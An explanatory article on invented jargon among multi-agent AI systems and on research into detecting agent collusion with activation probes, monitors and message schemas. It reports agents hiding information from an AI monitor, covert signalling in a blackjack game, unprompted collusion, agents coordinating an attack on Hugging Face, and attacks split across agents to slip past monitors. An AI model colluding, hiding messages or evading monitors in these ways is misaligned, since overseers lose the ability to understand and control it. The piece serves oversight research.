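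The language findings come from the platform's second run, which had eight separate worlds of ten agents each. Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth used a mixture. Four of the seven models were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.3), two were Chinese (DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max) and one was French (Mistral Medium 3.5). Most worlds ran for 16 days.

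| Expression | Where agents used it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| cold hands | Claude world | Independent reviewers |
| name-first | Claude world | Putting your own name to a claim and taking responsibility for it |
| clean null | OpenAI world | A confirmed absence of a signal, which counts as evidence |
| forge-smith | DeepSeek world | An agent that builds tools for others |
| ledger remembers who | Mistral world | Past actions stay on record and affect how others judge you |
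| cold read | Mixed world | A check by someone with no stake in the result |

One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", apparently meaning that three independent reviews had made the paper more accurate. Mistral agents repeated their phrase about the ledger nearly 5,000 times, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on Emergence's full report.

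Nobody asked the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Individual agents came up with phrases and others copied them. According to Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, some phrases became patterns for new ones. Many of the expressions concern trust. The run's design may have encouraged this, because it gave agents a reputation system as well as a central bank and a market for attention. SmarterArticles (2026), in *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language*, a commentary on the findings, points out that agents with a reputation to lose have more reason to develop words for trust.

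### How much was hard to understand?

Emergence classed 40% of messages in the Gemini world as opaque, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world. Language models made these judgements, following instructions to assess whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning of a message. The percentages are therefore model estimates, not counts of messages that people failed to understand.

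Other accounts give higher figures. SmarterArticles reports about 55% for Gemini, 50% for OpenAI, over 40% for Claude and 20% for DeepSeek, while Qwen and Mistral remained broadly clear. It also attributes the judgements to human reviewers, but The Insider is more convincing on this point because it describes the instructions that the language models received.

The two sets of percentages could describe different periods. SmarterArticles places the higher ones in the first days of the run. If the lower ones cover the whole run, the messages became easier to follow later, although The Insider reports that they became harder. Nobody outside the company can settle this without the transcripts, which Emergence had promised but not released by late September. The findings also hadn't been peer reviewed.

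A model could misjudge a phrase in either direction. It might mark "cold hands" as opaque when an observer who had read the previous day's messages would understand it. It might also pass "clean null" as clear because both words are familiar, and miss that agents used the phrase only after somebody had checked for a signal. The second error seems more serious because readers may not notice that a familiar phrase has a new meaning, whereas they would know to look up "forge-smith".

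*GlossoGen* (2026) uses a more mechanical measure called perplexity. An older language model, GPT-2, estimates how likely each next word (or part of a word) in a message was. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely options. Text that departs further from ordinary English usually has a higher perplexity.

Perplexity measures how unusual a message is, not how hard it is to understand. A list of part numbers would have high perplexity under GPT-2 but be clear to an engineer. A sentence about cold hands has normal grammar and common words, so it could have fairly low perplexity even if readers couldn't tell what it meant.

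### Secret language or jargon?

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) presented the findings as a story about secrecy. Emergence was more cautious, noting that shared jargon alone isn't evidence of deliberate concealment. Tony Thorne, a slang specialist at King's College London, compared the messages to James Joyce's prose and to professional jargon, which only insiders understand.

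The examples support the jargon explanation. Once a reader knows that cold hands are reviewers, the sentence about the paper makes sense. A DeepSeek agent's claim that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted" is harder to understand, but demurrage is a real word for a charge on holding an asset, and "ghosted" is internet slang for ignored. A short glossary would explain much of this shorthand, whereas a secret code would be designed to stay obscure to people without the key.

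Baronchelli, who has spent about twenty years studying how groups settle on shared words, sees the same process here. An agent introduces an expression, others adopt it, and soon nobody explains it. He finds the results exciting but worries about what shared conventions could help a group of agents do. OpenAI's agents also developed shorthand while coordinating their attack on Hugging Face.

In 2017, Facebook researchers trained agents to negotiate with each other. The agents' messages turned into repetitive strings because the training didn't reward proper English, so the researchers changed the training to keep the messages humanlike. According to SmarterArticles, news reports wrongly claimed that the agents had invented a secret language and that Facebook had shut them down in fear.

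Researchers could test for concealment by asking an agent what its expressions mean and comparing the answers with how the agents use them. They could also tell some groups of agents that people were reading their messages, and see whether those groups used more shorthand than the others. An agent that explained its terms honestly and wrote the same way whether or not it had been told about the readers would probably just be using jargon.

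Jargon can make messages hard to oversee even when no one intends to hide anything. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, warns that having a complete record of a conversation doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it. If an agent wrote "clean null on the deposit", an employee might think there was no deposit, when the agent meant that it had looked for a problem and found none.

### Did the shorthand save anything?

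iDNES.cz's *AI si vytváří vlastní jazyk. Lidem může ztížit dohled nad jejím chováním* reports that Niall Curry, an academic in Birmingham, suggested agents might develop their own language to communicate efficiently and reduce computing costs. The idea is reasonable because every extra token takes time and costs money, but the examples give it mixed support.

"Clean null" is shorter than "we checked and found no signal". But the sentence about the paper and the cold hands has 13 words, two more than "three independent reviewers checked the paper, and each review improved it". Repeating "ledger remembers who" thousands of times probably didn't save anything either. Word counts are only a rough guide to token counts, because an invented word or an unusual abbreviation can take more tokens than a common word of the same length.

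Any savings would also have been small compared with everything else the agents processed. The run used close to 50 billion tokens in more than 850,000 model calls, or nearly 59,000 tokens per call. Shortening one message by 20 tokens would save about 0.03% of an average call. Even if agents reread 200 old messages in each call, shortening each message by 20 tokens would save only about 7%. The agents also had no instruction to be brief, so imitation seems to explain most of the shorthand better than efficiency does.

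Other experiments show that time pressure can make messages shorter and less readable. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduced GlossoGen, a platform for studying how agents' communication changes. Researchers gave groups of agents either 2,000 or 150 seconds for a task and let some groups discuss their performance between rounds. Hard-to-read messages appeared when agents had little time and could discuss what to change. Agents with plenty of time stayed closer to English because they had no need to depart from it.

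Most runs with the short time limit failed, even when agents could review their work. In the runs that succeeded, agents used systematic codes, not just abbreviations, and the researchers argue that most people would struggle to decode them. This is stronger evidence that efficiency can produce opaque language than Emergence provides, because the researchers varied the time pressure and saw the messages change with it.

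Developers can also make agents write this way on purpose. *When LLMs Develop Languages*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a method in which several agents invent compact notations for solving problems. The method keeps the notations that give correct answers with fewer tokens, whether or not people can read them. A company that used such notation would have to weigh the lower cost against the time its staff would need to investigate a mistake.

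A glossary would be a sensible compromise. Agents could use short terms if they defined each one at first use, and the software could store the definitions with the log. That would add a few tokens once per term. But someone would have to check the glossary from time to time, because agents can gradually change what a word means without updating its definition.

### Detecting collusion from inside the models

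Jargon is hard to understand by accident, but agents can also hide information on purpose. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Oxford, studied agents that secretly work together against the interests of others. In one task, agents told to collude hid information from an AI monitor reading their public messages. The researchers therefore looked for collusion in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes between reading its input and writing its output.

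They tested four open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, from the Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has three parts:

- **Core** contains 50 committee discussions from 17 fields. The researchers used these to train their detectors.
- **Transfer** contains six other types of scenario, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news coverage.
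- **Stego** is a game of blackjack in which two agents share information without saying so openly.

The detector for one agent is called a probe. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. Training adjusts the weights until colluding agents tend to score higher than honest ones. The researchers then combine the scores of all the agents, because collusion involves a group of unknown size and membership.

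Suppose five agents score 0.1, 2.2, −0.3, 1.9 and 0.2. Honest agents average 0 and colluding agents average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability density of a score for a colluding agent divided by its density for an honest one. For a score x, this ratio is e^(2x − 2), which is about 11 for the second agent, 6 for the fourth and less than 1 for the rest. If the scores vary independently, these five scores are about 67 times as likely if only the second and fourth agents are colluding than if everyone is honest.

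Five agents can form 26 different groups of two or more. The software can use the highest ratio among these groups, which is 67 here, or the average, which is about 4. The highest ratio also identifies the likely colluders, but checking 26 groups increases the chance that one looks suspicious by accident. Rose and colleagues know of no method that is best for every group size and signal strength, and none of their methods came first on every task.

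The same approach can raise an alarm while agents are still talking. An operator that knows how honest agents' scores vary can multiply the average ratios from successive rounds and raise an alarm when the product reaches 100. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits false alarms to at most 1% of honest conversations, however often the software checks. If every round gave a ratio of 4, the product would be 64 after three rounds and 256 after four, so the alarm would come in the fourth round.

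### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The study measures detection with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. NARCBench's results reach 1.00 on familiar committee tasks.

The best method for each of the four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on blackjack, which the probes had not seen in training. AI monitors reading only the messages could tell colluding games from honest ones only if researchers first showed them examples of the kind of hidden signal involved. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games when its examples came from the committee tasks instead. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including all the honest ones, when researchers told it to look for suspicious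 behaviour.

The probes were less reliable on the other unfamiliar scenarios. Rose and colleagues also tried them on other researchers' experiments, in which agents had begun to collude without instructions. In one of these, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding runs, so a person reading the transcripts would have found little evidence of it. The probes worked only partly there, which suggests they had learned features of instructed collusion that don't always appear when agents start colluding by themselves.

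The blackjack result is also each model's best score among several methods. An operator wouldn't know in advance which method would work best on a new task, and choosing the wrong one could give a much worse result.

### Reading the instruction or the decision

In NARCBench, every colluding agent had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well just by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it. Their benchmark has 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews.

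The published type of NARCBench probe didn't distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A second detector, which flags agents whose internal state differs from normal, flagged 85% of refusers and 88% of colluders. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the agents' input before testing. The probe had therefore relied mostly on the prompt, which included a note telling the refusers that they had decided not to join in.

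NARCBench also scores conversations after the committee has voted. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule based only on votes for the colluders' choice reached 0.990 without examining any activations. The same rule detected nothing before the vote, when an operator could still prevent the result. They recommend scoring every attempt before the vote, whether or not it later succeeds.

Reading transcripts would not have been enough to catch the collusion either. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's secret choice before the vote. Even the best method for detecting collusion from the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts when false alarms were allowed in 1% of honest conversations.

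Activations did contain some information about agents' decisions. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on those choices reached an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed. In another test, they trained the goal of colluding into some agents, so no prompt mentioned it, and probes detected those agents with an AUROC of 0.995. But the probes could have been detecting some other trace of the extra training.

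A probe that only recognises an instruction can still be useful, because an operator would want to know if an outsider had told its agent to collude. But the operator can usually search its own agents' prompts directly, which takes less work and is easier to explain to an investigator.

The probe trained on free choices caught 45% of attempts with a 1% false-alarm rate. If a company ran 10,000 conversations between agents each day and ten involved collusion, the probe would catch four or five of those and also flag about 100 honest conversations. Only about one alarm in 23 would be correct. A different style of prompt could make this worse, because Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold set on one wording did not guarantee the intended false-alarm rate on another.

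### Access to every agent's internals

A company can read the activations of an open-weight model that it runs itself, and a developer can read those of its own models. A company that uses somebody else's model over the internet would normally need the developer to run the probe or provide the data.

Combining evidence across a group is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. An investigator looking for a price agreement between two hotels' agents would ideally have activations from both. Either hotel could refuse to share them because they might reveal its prices, customers or private instructions. If the agents used different models, the investigator would also need a separate probe for each model, and the probes' scores would have to be comparable.

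The hotels could instead run the probes themselves and share only the scores. This would protect more of their private data, but a hotel involved in the price agreement could report a false score. A signature on the score would show which hotel sent it, but not whether that hotel had run the probe honestly. Activation monitoring therefore looks most practical within one company, or at a model developer that hosts several customers' agents and has permission to examine them.

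In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) classify deployments by who can impose rules. One organisation may control all the agents, several may agree on common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The researchers identify communication that drifts beyond human understanding as a risk, and warn that some oversight methods depend on properties of today's models that may not last. One such property could be agents' habit of writing mostly in ordinary language.

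### Keeping messages understandable

A handoff schema is a fixed set of fields that an agent must fill in when it passes work to another. Suppose one agent has finished checking a venue contract and writes "three cold hands, clean null on liability, B name-first". A schema might require this instead:

```
{
  "document": "venue contract",
  "independentReviews": 3,
  "liabilityProblemsFound": 0,
  "responsibleAgent": "B"
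}
```

An employee can understand this without having seen the agents' earlier messages, and software can stop the contract if it has had fewer than two reviews. But the shorthand "clean null" means that somebody looked for problems, while zero problems found in the schema could also mean that nobody looked. The designer would need another field to record whether the search took place. A free-text note would preserve more detail, but agents could start using the shorthand again there.

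The financial research system VST shows that agents can work with the fields in structured message envelopes. Its developers tested whether the structure improved the system's results, but not whether it helped people understand the messages.

An interaction graph shows agents as points and their messages or handoffs as arrows. Software can draw one from metadata, so the graph is useful even when nobody understands the text. It can reveal that two agents that should work separately exchange messages every hour. Mohsin and Rahman cite research in which attackers divided an attack among several agents and got past monitors that checked one agent at a time, unless the defender knew which agents belonged together. A graph could help a defender find those connections.

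The graph is easy to produce but leaves out what the agents said. If two hotels' agents exchange four messages, the arrows look the same whether the agents are booking overflow rooms or fixing prices. In a busy system, the graph can also become too crowded for a person to read. Rose and colleagues cite SentinelAgent, an existing framework that models agents' interactions as graphs, so the idea is past the proposal stage, but the framework's existence doesn't show how much such graphs help a human investigator.

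Paraphrasing uses another model to rewrite each message in plain language before the recipient sees it. The recipient gets the meaning but not the original wording, which may disrupt hidden signals as well as jargon. The extra model call adds delay and cost to every message. The rewrite could also drop an important qualification or change "up to 120 dollars" to "120 dollars".

Rose and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrasing failed to stop hidden signals. A model paraphrasing jargon would need the agents' glossary, or it might mistranslate "clean null" as "no result". Paraphrasing also invalidates the sender's signature, so the operator would have to keep the signed original as evidence and mark the paraphrase as the operator's own. If the two versions differed in meaning, staff would need to know which one the recipient had acted on.

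A company could find out more directly whether messages are understandable by testing the people who have to read them. It could give a reviewer the log of a completed task and ask who approved the deposit, why an agent rejected the first hotel and which agent was responsible for the final choice. It could then compare the answers with tool records and what the agents did. This would catch misunderstandings the reviewer hadn't noticed, which asking whether the log seemed clear would miss.

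Half the reviewers could also receive a glossary. If they did much better than the others, the company would know that jargon was the main problem and that definitions would largely solve it. If both groups did badly, the log might be missing important messages, or the agents might have relied on knowledge they never wrote down.

Reviewing 100 exchanges in these tests at five minutes each would take one person more than eight hours, and the company would have to repeat the test as the agents' language changed. The language models that judged Emergence's messages are faster, but a company would need to compare their judgements with people's answers before relying on them. Regularly testing a small sample seems worth the effort for agents that handle payments or make other consequential decisions.

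Developers should also keep monitoring results out of the agents' training. If agents are rewarded for low scores on a collusion monitor, they may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to stop colluding. Similarly, an agent rewarded whenever an AI judge finds its messages clear might learn to write fluent explanations that leave out the difficult parts.

Some experiments support this concern. Mohsin and Rahman cite work in which collusion emerged when researchers trained agents against an overseer, and Rose and colleagues cite findings that monitoring of models' written reasoning becomes fragile under training pressure. In another experiment that both papers cite, telling colluding agents that a probe was watching was enough to reduce the number it caught at the same alarm threshold.

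A developer that keeps the monitor's scores out of training gives up a convenient way to correct bad behaviour. It can still investigate what caused an alarm, such as a task that rewards agents for hiding mistakes, and fix that. But if it keeps changing the training until the alarm stops, it is again selecting for agents that the monitor doesn't catch. A second monitor that the developer never uses to make training decisions would help reveal this.

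A company that controls all the agents can introduce any of these measures alone. Two companies would have to agree on a schema, and neither could easily make the other keep monitor scores out of training. On the open internet, an agent can at least refuse an unclear request and ask the sender to restate it in agreed fields. The agent's company might lose some bookings this way, but its employees could tell what the agent had accepted.
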